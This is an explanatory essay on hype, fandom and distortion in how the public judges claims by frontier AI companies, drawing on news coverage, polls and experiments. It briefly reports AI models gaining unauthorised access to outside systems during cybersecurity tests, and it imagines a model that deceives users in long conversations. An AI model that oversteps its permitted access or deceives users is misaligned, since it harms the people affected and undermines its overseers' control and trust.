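# Hype, fandom and credibility in claims by AI companies

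## What hype, fandom and distortion mean

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability. These frontier developers sell access to their models and also supply much of what outsiders know about the models, including test results, demonstrations, safety reports and forecasts. Several of their leaders say publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe. Customers, investors, voters and governments therefore have to judge claims about AI from speakers who profit from being believed.

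Anthropic and OpenAI are in the odd position of seeking investors while warning about the dangers of AI. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public, in November 2026, it raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and finished its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion. In its filing for the sale, Anthropic devoted 93 pages to risk factors, the section that tells investors what could go wrong, and listed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among them, as Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. Within a fortnight in June 2026, both companies had published papers calling for a global slowdown in frontier AI development, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic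 warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*.

People read this behaviour in opposite ways. The British politician Darren Jones wrote to the heads of the UN and the OECD that the debate ranged from fears of "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Both readings can be partly right. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese news report on a discussion among TechCrunch editors, gives Kirsten Korosec's view that many of the people issuing warnings may be truly worried, but that the warnings also benefit their companies commercially. A company's motive does not settle whether its claim is true, and judging that starts with identifying what sort of claim it is.

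### Three kinds of claim

A capability claim is a claim that a model can do something. It is the easiest kind of claim to test, because someone independent of the company can watch the model try the task. One clean success shows that the model can do the task, though not how often it will succeed. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools.

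A safety assurance is a developer's claim that its product or conduct is safe. A single failure can refute such a claim, which good runs can support but never quite prove. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic told investors four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. The weight of that finding depends on who looked, at which records, and for how long. Some assurances are promises, which can be checked only against the company's later conduct. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the first day of trading that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe.

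A risk warning is a claim that an AI system, or AI in general, is or will be dangerous. Warnings about things that have already happened, like those four break-ins, can be investigated now, but warnings about the future are much harder to check. 凤凰网 also reports that a manager of alignment work (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and that the TechCrunch editor Anthony Ha objected that the figure looked like a subjective guess with no calculation anyone could verify. His objection seems fair as a criticism of the figure's precision, but it gives little reason to think the true figure is lower, because an unsupported guess can be too high or too low. Outsiders can examine the reasoning behind such a warning and check whether the smaller events it predicts along the way occur.

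It is a mistake to treat evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another. A company can demonstrate an impressive model without showing that it is safe or that it is dangerous, and a critic who catches a company inflating a test score has not shown that the model is harmless.

### Hype and its neighbours

People usually think of hype as "puffery and promotion", according to Lewis (2025) in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism*, and this is part of why they dismiss it so easily. Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, a philosophical essay on attributing human traits to machines, defines hype more strictly as "the misrepresentation and over-inflation of AI capabilities and performance". This definition doesn't require an intent to deceive. One of Placani's examples is an engineer who described his robot vacuum cleaner as "friendly" and credited it with four emotions, presumably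 without meaning to mislead anyone.

In another of Placani's examples, health professionals compared answers from doctors and from ChatGPT to 195 patient questions. They rated about 45% of the chatbot's answers empathetic or very empathetic, against fewer than 5% of the doctors'. Placani counts it as hype to go further and claim that ChatGPT has empathy, which the ratings cannot support because they only assess the text of the answers.

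Hype also comes from researchers, whom Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, treats as key players in producing it. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, describe one way this happens. AI researchers give ordinary words such as "agent" or "reasoning" a narrow technical sense, but the public hears the ordinary one, so a researcher can mislead people while sincerely meaning the narrow sense. For example, the paper that popularised "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, left open whether the model was really reasoning, but has "Elicits Reasoning" in its title.

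Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, a study of how ChatGPT became a sensation, argues that comparing claims with facts misses what hype is. Bareis describes hype as a social process in which promoters make an exaggerated promise, journalists and users spread it, and the excitement attracts money and followers. Bareis thinks the promoters mostly do not lie, because they do not care enough about the truth to bother. This plausibly explains how hype spreads, but a listener who has to decide what to believe still needs to compare claims with the facts. A definition that serves that listener draws on both writers: hype is promotion that leads people to expect more of a technology than the evidence supports.

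Whether a claim is hype depends on the evidence available when it was made. Suppose a researcher predicts that a model will manage some task within a year, gives her reasons, and says how unsure she is. If she turns out to be wrong, she was too optimistic, but she wasn't hyping. A salesman who promised the same thing with no grounds was hyping, even if the model arrived on schedule. Judgments of hype can also become outdated, because a description that exaggerated what models could do in 2023 may be accurate for those of 2026.

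Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses "deep hype" for promises of a transformed civilisation that are so distant and vague that almost nobody can verify them in the present. His main example is artificial general intelligence, a system that could do any intellectual task a human can. The concept is useful, but it also limits what critics can claim, because if nobody can check a promise today, nobody can show today that it is false. Critics can still say that the speaker has offered no date, no reasons or no sense of the uncertainty, and that the promise claims more than its support allows.

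Promotional content is a broader category than hype. It is material that a company or its allies publish to win customers, investors, recruits or political support, such as advertisements, launch posts, keynote talks and staged demonstrations. It is defined by its purpose, not its accuracy, so a wholly promotional launch post can still be completely correct. Some documents serve two purposes. A system card, in which a developer reports a new model's test results and known risks, informs safety researchers and also shows buyers what the model can do.

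### Criticism that borrows the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*. Criti-hype is criticism that accepts a seller's inflated claims about a technology and treats them as reasons for fear. The Vice podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, with Vinsel as guest, applied the idea to AI, social media and biogenetics.

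Software that claims to read emotions from faces shows the difference between criti-hype and criticism with evidence of its own. A critic who warns that employers will soon know what every worker secretly feels is assuming that the software works as the vendor claims. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, describes critics who drew on psychological research instead. While the EU was drafting its AI Act, civil society groups argued that such software depends on a theory, repeatedly contradicted by research, that expressions correspond uniformly to inner states. The first draft only required companies to notify users and add some privacy protection. Advocates objected that such rules could legitimise a practice with almost no scientific basis, and the final Act prohibited emotion detection at work and in education, with exemptions for criminal investigations. Sharma advises campaigners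 to ask first whether a system works at all.

A warning is criti-hype only if the seller's claim it accepts is inflated. If a company says its model can break into computer networks, and it can, then a critic who accepts this and worries about it is well informed. So nobody can call a warning criti-hype without first checking the capability claim. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises Vinsel's separate complaint that academics who deplore the harms of technology often study the latest hyped invention instead of the things hurting people now. This complaint is about priorities, and it could be right even if every fear about the new invention were sound.

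### Fandom and informed preference

Fandom is a lasting emotional loyalty, shared with others, to a company, product or founder that fans defend against rivals. Writers on AI hype describe something similar but don't study it directly. Bareis calls the audience a collaborator in hype and says a grand promise can unite people through "feelings of belonging and identity with a peer group". Belsunces Gonçalves says charismatic leaders often champion hype, and communities form around the vision they offer. Finding out how many users of AI products feel this way requires surveys and experiments.

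A person can strongly prefer one company's product without being a fan. A programmer may favor a company's model because it fixed more of her bugs than the alternatives did. If she would switch on finding that a rival's model now fixes more, she has an informed preference. A fan who hears about the rival's better result assumes the test is wrong and looks for the flaw. Settled hostility to a company can work the same way, when people have friends who share it and a ready explanation for every piece of good news.

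### What counts as distortion

Distortion is a shift in belief caused by who speaks or how a claim is presented, beyond what the speaker's reliability and the evidence justify. A logo, a confident tone or a shared loyalty can cause it. Listeners should still consider who is speaking. If outsiders have repeated a company's past tests and got the same numbers, its next number deserves more trust than one from a company that keeps having to issue corrections.

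A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a statement is if the claim behind it is true than if that claim is false. If a company would make the same statement either way, the ratio is one, and the statement gives readers no reason to change their minds.

A motive to sell can make a statement worthless as evidence, but it does not normally make the statement evidence for the opposite. Someone who suspects that an AI company is calling its product dangerous to boost sales overcorrects if the warning leaves them less worried than before, unless they have reason to think that companies give such warnings more often when there is no danger.

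Distortion can make people too skeptical as well as too credulous. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) cites critics who dismissed Elon Musk's warnings about AI as a way to increase sales, and describes some other objections to AI safety work as attacks on character more than arguments. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, which is itself critical of the industry, accepts that marketing departments and even journalists constantly spread misinformation, but argues that calling things hype is "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is going on.

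Three invented cases show how the definitions work.

A company about to sell shares announces that its model has found serious flaws in widely used software, timing the announcement to please investors. Outside engineers repeat the work and find the same flaws. The announcement is promotional, but it isn't hype, because the evidence supports it. An investor who waited for the engineers' findings before believing it reasoned well. Another who believed it at once because he adores the founder also holds a true belief, but he formed it through distortion. Placani makes the same point about moral judgements of AI, which can be correct even when the way someone reached them is faulty.

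In the second case, a safety researcher tells reporters that her team has stopped its model from deceiving users. She sincerely believes this, so she is not lying, but the team tested only short conversations, and the model still deceives users in long ones. Whether she is hyping depends on what she says. "We saw no deception in short conversations" would be accurate, and anyone who exaggerated it would be solely responsible for doing so. But she says "Our model no longer deceives people" in an interview meant to promote the product, which leads the public to expect more than the tests support.

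Finally, suppose a company correctly warns that its new model can help an amateur attack a power grid, and publishes the test records. A columnist who has long distrusted the company calls the warning an advertisement without opening the records. He is entitled to give the company's word alone little weight, perhaps none. But the records are a different kind of evidence, which he could have asked an expert to examine, and he dismisses them because they came from the company.

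### What would show distortion

Researchers can test for distortion by randomly assigning people to read the same text, such as a safety report, under one of two company names. Any difference in belief between the groups, beyond chance, must come from the name, but it may not all be distortion because the companies may have earned different levels of trust. The experiment gives stronger evidence of distortion when the companies have similar records, when the name is invented, or when each company's admirers find the report more believable under that company's name. In the last case, at least one group is probably giving the name more weight than the company's record supports, although the groups might also know different facts about the companies.

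The other method compares beliefs with later outcomes. Researchers ask people what AI models will be able to do in a year, then score the answers when the year is up. If a company's admirers repeatedly expect too much of it, or its detractors too little, loyalty or hostility is a likely cause, though other errors could produce the same pattern. One bad forecast proves almost nothing, so the method requires many. It works best for claims about capabilities and worst for warnings of human extinction, because humanity surviving for ten years would be little evidence against a forecast that put the risk at 10%.

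## How promotion and criticism reach the public, and what the public believes

Few people read the system card for a new AI model. Most hear about the model from a news report, a video or a colleague, after several people have relayed the claims about it.

Suppose a developer reports in a system card that its model completed 70% of a set of programming tasks, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts worked. The launch post gives the 70% figure but doesn't mention the five attempts. An engineer at the company writes on her own account that the model now does most of her job. A reporter quotes her under a headline saying the company claims its AI can do most of a programmer's work. A commentator who saw only the headline tells his listeners that programming is finished as a career. Nobody lied, but the company dropped the most important qualification before any journalist saw the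 claim, the engineer replaced a measurement with an impression, and the commentator left out that the claim came from the company selling the model.

Survey results lose their qualifications in the same way, which readers can easily check by comparing the survey question with the headline. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) describes a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI. A third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of employees. Fortune's headline described executives as trusting AI over their own judgment "twice as often". But the survey measured how many people trusted AI over their own judgment, not how often they did so, and it covered only people who already use AI.

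Hostile coverage also exaggerates. A poll for CNBC asked over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine technology executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI, and most chose "don't trust" for every one. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs*, reported the question accurately, but the summary above the article described the executives as "deeply loathed". Many people probably doubt that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, will be careful with AI but don't loathe him.

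### News coverage

The complaint that journalists repeat what companies tell them goes back some years. In 2018 researchers examined eight months of AI reporting in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on industry products, announcements or initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia, according to the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

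Coverage since then looks less enthusiastic. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of newspapers in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023 that found more critical reporting than people had assumed. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three prominent US dailies were cautious in tone and wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) reports that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal write about generative AI mostly in terms of its effects on society and the economy.

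Vicsek and colleagues also found that the tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Perhaps this is because nobody in those articles disagreed. The tone could also have influenced whom reporters quoted, since a reporter writing a positive article about a new product may see no need to call an outside expert. In both cases, noticing that everyone quoted sells the product gives readers some indication of how thoroughly the reporter checked the claims.

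The general habits of newspapers also strongly influence the tone of AI news. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 12,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 9,000 were mainly about AI. The other 4,000 served as a comparison group and either only mentioned AI or matched the search by accident, such as through the name "Air India". They used two language models to state the moral of each story. In North American articles about AI, the morals leaned towards "risk", "greed" and "skepticism" and away from "progress" and "cooperation".

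North American newspapers were more negative in general. Their articles about AI had a 33% chance of being negative and their comparison articles a 41% chance, while the highest figures in any other region were 15% and 25%. So North American coverage of AI was fairly mild by those newspapers' own standards.

North American articles on AI were also 15 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap fell to 5 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was. Because warning about AI tends to make an article sound negative, this adjustment may hide some of the concern they were looking for. The simple comparison with other news seems more informative, though its data ended more than two years ago.

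An article's tone doesn't reliably show who supplied its facts. A reporter can write an alarming article about a new model based only on the developer's announcement, and this is one way criti-hype gets into newspapers.

Some claims reach lawmakers directly rather than through the press. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, in which 21 people testified over 15 hours, and found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach argues that they used the hearings to make some kinds of regulation look sensible and others infeasible or even anti-American. This is plausible, but a count of affiliations can't establish it. People from the industry disagree with each other, and the senators devoted the last hearing to "Insiders' Perspectives". Leach also asserts that AI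 models copy their training material instead of learning from it, a claim about capability that needs checking as much as any company's.

### Paid promotion

A company can also pay to reach people without going through a reporter. It might hire a popular video creator to show its product to followers who already like and trust the creator. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides, creators should disclose such payments clearly. The guides also cover free products and employment, so an engineer who praises her employer's model from a personal account should make clear where she works. Disclosures of payment usually leave out how much the company paid and whether it approved the script.

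Political advertising is harder to trace. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported the launch of Leading the Future, a network of political groups opposed to strict AI regulation, with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Frontier developers and their investors are thus paying for political messages on both sides of the regulation debate. US political action committees have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but nonprofit advocacy groups generally don't have to disclose theirs publicly. An advertisement shows viewers the name of the group that paid for it, but that name may not mention AI or the company that funded the group. Few viewers will look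 up the filings.

### Matt Shumer's essay

Promotion can also spread without an advertising budget. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, an investor and the chief executive of the AI company HyperWrite, published an essay called "Something Big Is Happening". It has reportedly had more than 80 million views. A view normally means the post appeared on someone's screen, so the number of people who read it to the end will be far lower. Shumer argued that AI had crossed a threshold and could now help create its successors. He wrote that one recent model had "something that felt, for the first time, like judgment", and he urged readers to subscribe to the most advanced tools.

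Shumer stands to gain if more people buy AI products. Paulo Carvão wrote in Forbes that some of the essay's advice was sound, but that the essay read at times like a sales pitch, with paid subscriptions as insurance against becoming obsolete. Dan Milmo and Aisha Down pointed out in The Guardian that Shumer had once wrongly announced a model as the "top open-source model". The false announcement should count for more than the financial stake because it is part of Shumer's own record, while thousands of people have a stake in AI and many of them describe it accurately.

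The essay mixes claims that need to be judged differently. Shumer told CNBC that his core message was that workers should start experimenting with AI tools, and a reader can test that advice for the price of a month's subscription. His report of what felt like judgment may be honest, but a feeling about one session is little evidence of how often the model gets things right. Hardly any reader could check his claim about AI building AI. The successes or failures of later models cannot settle whether the essay was hype.

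Shumer's critics exaggerated as well. Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter attacking the AI industry, annotated the essay and complained that it made coding models seem to work without human input and correctly "every time (or ever!)". It was fair to worry that readers would think the models need no human input and are always correct. But "or ever" implies that the models never work correctly, which can't be right, and Zitron had conceded in the same comment that they could test products and fix some bugs.

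### What critics stand to gain

Zitron sells subscriptions, and other critics sell books. In 2025, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's *The AI Con* argued that AI is badly oversold, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicted that it will become powerful enough to kill everyone. The two books can't both be right about where AI is heading, but all four authors gain from sales, so that motive doesn't help readers choose between them.

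Campaign groups depend on donors, who may give more when the danger looks urgent. Newspapers also have interests. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles to train models, and its reporters still cover the company. Politicians can win votes by opposing the industry or lose their seats by siding with it. In Missouri, voters removed half of a city council over a $6 billion data centre, which was then blocked, according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*.

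Rival companies may have the most direct interest in discrediting an AI company's claims. Axios also reports that soon after Anthropic unveiled a new model, Dario Amodei repeated his concern that AI could cause a "serious employment crisis", and Altman called this "fear-based marketing". Altman competes with Amodei for customers, staff and investors, so he gains if people stop taking Amodei seriously. But he may also understand better than most how AI companies market themselves.

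A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to look for what they have left out, but it does not show that the claim is false. A launch post might omit the number of attempts behind a test score, and a critical newsletter might omit the tasks the model handled well.

### What people believe

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. Although the overall share has barely changed since 2023, concern rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 between 2024 and 2026, and fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.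 A Gallup survey of Generation Z also found that the share who said AI made them excited fell from 36% to 22% in a year, according to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026).

In February 2026, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults. The figure was also 59% in 2024, but distrust has since fallen among Republicans (from 60% to 53%) and risen among Democrats (from 59% to 65%). More people, 67%, lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI.

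Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%, and 41% of them had no trust at all. The question covered any business that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets, so the answers don't measure trust in frontier developers specifically.

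The CNBC poll asked whether people trusted particular tech leaders to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft ranked highest at 35%, followed by Altman at 31%, Elon Musk at 30% and Mark Zuckerberg at 29%, according to TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026). Amodei got 24%, and Alex Karp of the data company Palantir ranked last at 19%.

These numbers probably overstate active distrust, especially of the less famous executives. The percentages that Wilkins and TechSpot give for trust and distrust add up to 100, so respondents apparently had no way to say that they didn't know. Gottfried and colleagues found that only 6% of US adults used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT, so many of the people who picked "don't trust" for Amodei may never have heard of him. His score is therefore weak evidence that talking about danger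 has not won him any trust.

Some of the distrust has little to do with AI. In the summer of 2026, only 47% of the 1,075 adults aged 18 to 34 in Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) had a positive or neutral view of capitalism. A generation with that attitude is unlikely to view the head of any large company favorably.

People trust AI companies more than some other institutions to use AI responsibly. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives AI companies a net score of −14, compared with −18 for large technology companies and −22 for news organisations. A negative score means that more people distrust than trust the institution. The result suggests that news organisations can't assume the public trusts them more than AI companies. But because the question was about using AI, it doesn't show that people believe AI companies over the journalists who report on them.

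Attitudes to AI researchers are more mixed. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists*, asked US adults to rate AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on 13 qualities, from 1 to 5, with higher scores being better. Among the 1,716 respondents in February 2025, AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence, compared with 3.91 for scientists in general. The gap was much wider for trustworthiness, at 2.97 against 3.56. AI scientists got their lowest score, 2.33, on unintended consequences. The public seems to think that these researchers are technically competent, but to doubt that their work will turn out as they intend.

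Political ideology accounted for only 2% of the variation in views of AI science in 2025, compared with 17% for science in general and 31% for climate science in 2023. The weak link between ideology and views of AI science may not last, since Pew found a gap between the parties a year later.

### Reactions to AI news and AI marketing

Polls show that people distrust AI companies, but not what happens when someone reads a particular claim. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, tested this with 1,491 US adults in March and April 2024. They randomly assigned people to read three short passages, on language, medicine and romance, that described either AI advances or other scientific advances. Readers then rated how far they trusted each one. Those who read about AI were less trusting in every area, by 0.75 standard deviations for language,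 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for romance. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers spread, and a difference of more than one is very large.)

These results should not be attributed entirely to the label "AI", because the passages differed in many other ways. On romance, one group read about chatbot companions such as Replika, while the other read about the roles of oxytocin and dopamine in love. Readers could reasonably be warier of a commercial chatbot than of a finding about hormones. The gap was smallest for the medical passages, which were better matched, with one describing an algorithm for detecting cervical cancer and the other an early-stage treatment for ovarian cancer. Most of that gap was associated with readers finding the AI advance less exciting and less beneficial. An experiment that described the same advance with and without AI would come closer to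 isolating distortion.

Advertising AI can also put people off. *AI-focused marketing risks eroding trust, says new research* (Williams, 2025) describes a study in which Hector Gonzalez Jimenez of ESCP Business School and three colleagues at NOVA IMS analysed more than 8,600 social media posts from Amazon, Google and Apple, then ran three experiments with 700 consumers. Consumers thought messages that emphasised AI were exaggerated and were less inclined to engage with the service, but they became more willing when companies emphasised their human staff. The aversion to AI was especially strong in healthcare and luxury goods, and after a problem such as a lost booking.

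The researchers also compared boastful messages with honest ones, and the style made less difference for AI than for human staff. This suggests that consumers were reacting more to the AI than to the bragging, so a company may not be able to fix the problem by toning down its advertisements. But the experiments measured what people said they would do, and they dealt with customer service, where people often want sympathy, so it's unclear how far the result applies to a programmer choosing a coding model.

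People are less hostile to AI in what they do than in what they say, and many evidently use products from companies they don't trust. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of US adults use chatbots and 24% use them every day. Three in ten said chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% said chatbots hurt it.

### Distrust and dismissal

In US polls, most people already doubt that AI companies will behave responsibly. People who worry about AI hype often imagine instead a public that believes whatever the companies say. For the US public, unwarranted dismissal is as real a risk as credulity. Someone who distrusts a developer can easily ignore everything it publishes, including test results that outsiders have reproduced and reports of its own models' failures.

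The polls can't show how common this is, because Pew, Gallup and CNBC asked whether companies or executives would act responsibly, not whether people would believe a particular test score. The ratings that Walter and colleagues collected suggest that many people could doubt that a company will act responsibly and still believe its test scores. Distrust also doesn't have to make people complacent about danger. In Pew's February survey, 63% said that AI was advancing too quickly, and anyone who thinks its developers are careless has an extra reason to want them to slow down. Dismissing companies' claims may therefore do the most damage when the claims are accurate good news, such as that a medical tool works or that a model passed a safety test.

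Telling this audience to be more suspicious of AI companies would add little, because most of them already are, and more suspicion won't help them tell a good claim from a bad one. The advice makes more sense for managers, who were more trusting in the survey Batchelder described and who often decide which AI tools everyone else at work will use.

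## Loyalty to AI products and companies among users

People can distrust AI companies in general and still be devoted to one company's product. A man who has confided in a chatbot for a year may find it painful to read that it handles suicidal users badly, and may look for reasons to dismiss the report. A programmer whose friends all favour one company may lose standing with them by admitting that a rival's model is safer. People like to think they chose well, so a manager who persuaded her firm to buy a thousand subscriptions has a reason to overrate the product. Someone who dislikes a rival company may be too quick to believe that it faked a test result.

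However, loyal users often know the product well, so evidence of loyalty is not yet evidence of bias.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to an older model, GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026.

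*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the first protest. About 13% expressed practical dependence; one creative professional called the loss a blow to their business. About 27% expressed emotional attachment, and 6% expressed both. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Some of the anger was about having no say. Among the 31 posts that used words like "forced" or "imposed", about half also mentioned users' rights, compared with 15% of the rest. Lai treats this as suggestive because there were so few such posts. The sample came from only 381 accounts, all belonging to people who cared enough to post, so the 27% doesn't measure what share of ChatGPT users are attached to a model.

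A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), suggests that attachment to a model is quite different from loyalty to the company behind it. Wu collected 61,846 #Keep4o posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. The most common theme was how OpenAI had handled the matter and whether users could trust it, slightly ahead of people's experiences with GPT-4o. In 46% of the posts that made a demand, users wanted the company to explain itself or take responsibility.

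These users loved GPT-4o but were furious with OpenAI. Their attachment to the model probably didn't make them more inclined to believe the company's safety assurances, and it could have made them less inclined. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, and people who relied on GPT-4o had an obvious reason to reject that claim.

Only about 2% of the posts were mainly about alternatives. Wu cites the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that loyalty affects whether customers leave a declining firm or stay and complain. But people also stay because leaving is difficult. Someone who has spent a year learning how to get good results from one model may keep using it without feeling any loyalty.

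Neither study measured how attached users judge safety claims. The nearest evidence is Wu's finding that 21% of the posts that made demands opposed changes to the model's behaviour, a category that includes safety mechanisms. For example, OpenAI had begun sending some emotionally sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had picked. A user could believe that this protects people in crisis and still resent it when she is only sad, so opposing the measure doesn't show that she doubts the safety claim behind it. The figure is also provisional, because an AI model sorted the posts and Wu has not yet compared its sorting of the demands with a human reader's.

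Many campaigners complained that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* by running three OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations with distressed users. An automated judge gave GPT-4o 8.73 out of 10 for empathy and the newer GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini scored higher for detecting a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) and somewhat lower for avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

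If these scores are right, the campaigners were fighting for a model that was more likely to miss that someone was in danger, a fault few of them could have noticed in their own chats. But the researchers' company owns the scoring tool, which may have missed real differences in empathy because all the empathy scores were very close to the maximum. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5 that users were complaining about in August. Users who found the new models colder may well have noticed a real change in tone.

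### Switching over the Pentagon dispute

Posting takes little effort, so it is useful to look at what customers do. In late February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives data from the app-analytics firm Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day, on 28 February, and over four days they averaged three times their level in the previous month. US downloads of Claude rose 37% on 27 February and another 51% the next day. Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Subscription revenue from the Claude app also rose by 28% and then 25%, so some of the new interest came from people willing to pay.

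*Pathways to AGI* (2026) interprets the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its market may be better aligned than critics had assumed. This is plausible, but a few days of data are weak evidence for it. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, and its daily US users were down only 2% from the previous week. Claude had also been rising for a month. It ranked 124th on 28 January and had apparently climbed about 100 places by 22 February, before the dispute came to a head.

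The customers' reasons are also unclear. They may have objected to military AI, disliked the administration, or first heard of Claude through the news coverage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian-leaning think tank, praising a company that "stood up to the government", but someone could admire Anthropic for that without thinking Claude is safe. The episode is decent evidence that a reputation for principle can win customers quickly. Testing whether a reputation for safety has the same effect would require asking the new subscribers why they joined and checking how many were still paying six months later.

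### What names do to human readers

In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues asked 505 US adults to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as treating tradition as proof. The researchers told some participants that a human had written the comments, others that an AI had, and others that the two had worked together. A control group was told nothing about the author.

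Readers gave the faulty comments an average of 3.35 when they thought a human had written them, 2.53 when they thought an AI had, and 2.40 when they had no label. The labels made little difference to scores for the sound comments. The difference for the faulty comments is clearly a distortion, because who wrote an argument doesn't affect whether it contains a fallacy. Faulty comments labeled as AI-written scored about the same as unlabeled ones, so readers seem to have been too generous to humans more than they were prejudiced against AI.

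A national label had less effect. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 US adults debate a chatbot that argued against their view, either on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. Half read that it was "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, and half that it was "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one, but everyone talked to GPT-4o. Before the debate, participants trusted the "Chinese" model's intentions less, though they thought it just as capable. After three rounds, it had changed their minds about as much as the "American" one.

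These results are compatible. Liu and colleagues' participants had to answer the chatbot's arguments, which may have held their attention better than the label did, while Nahar and colleagues' participants rated a series of short comments. Neither debate topic was about China, and a "Chinese" model defending Chinese policy might have met more resistance.

Neither experiment is strong evidence about loyalty, because DiscoveryAI is fictional and participants could not already have been fans of it. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) reports a survey about real products. Among 405 people in China who had used both domestic and foreign AI, those with more trust in institutions felt warmer towards the Chinese model DeepSeek relative to ChatGPT. This fits the idea that group identity affects how people see AI products, but people who trust institutions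 may differ in other ways, such as what they use the models for.

### AI judges favour names too

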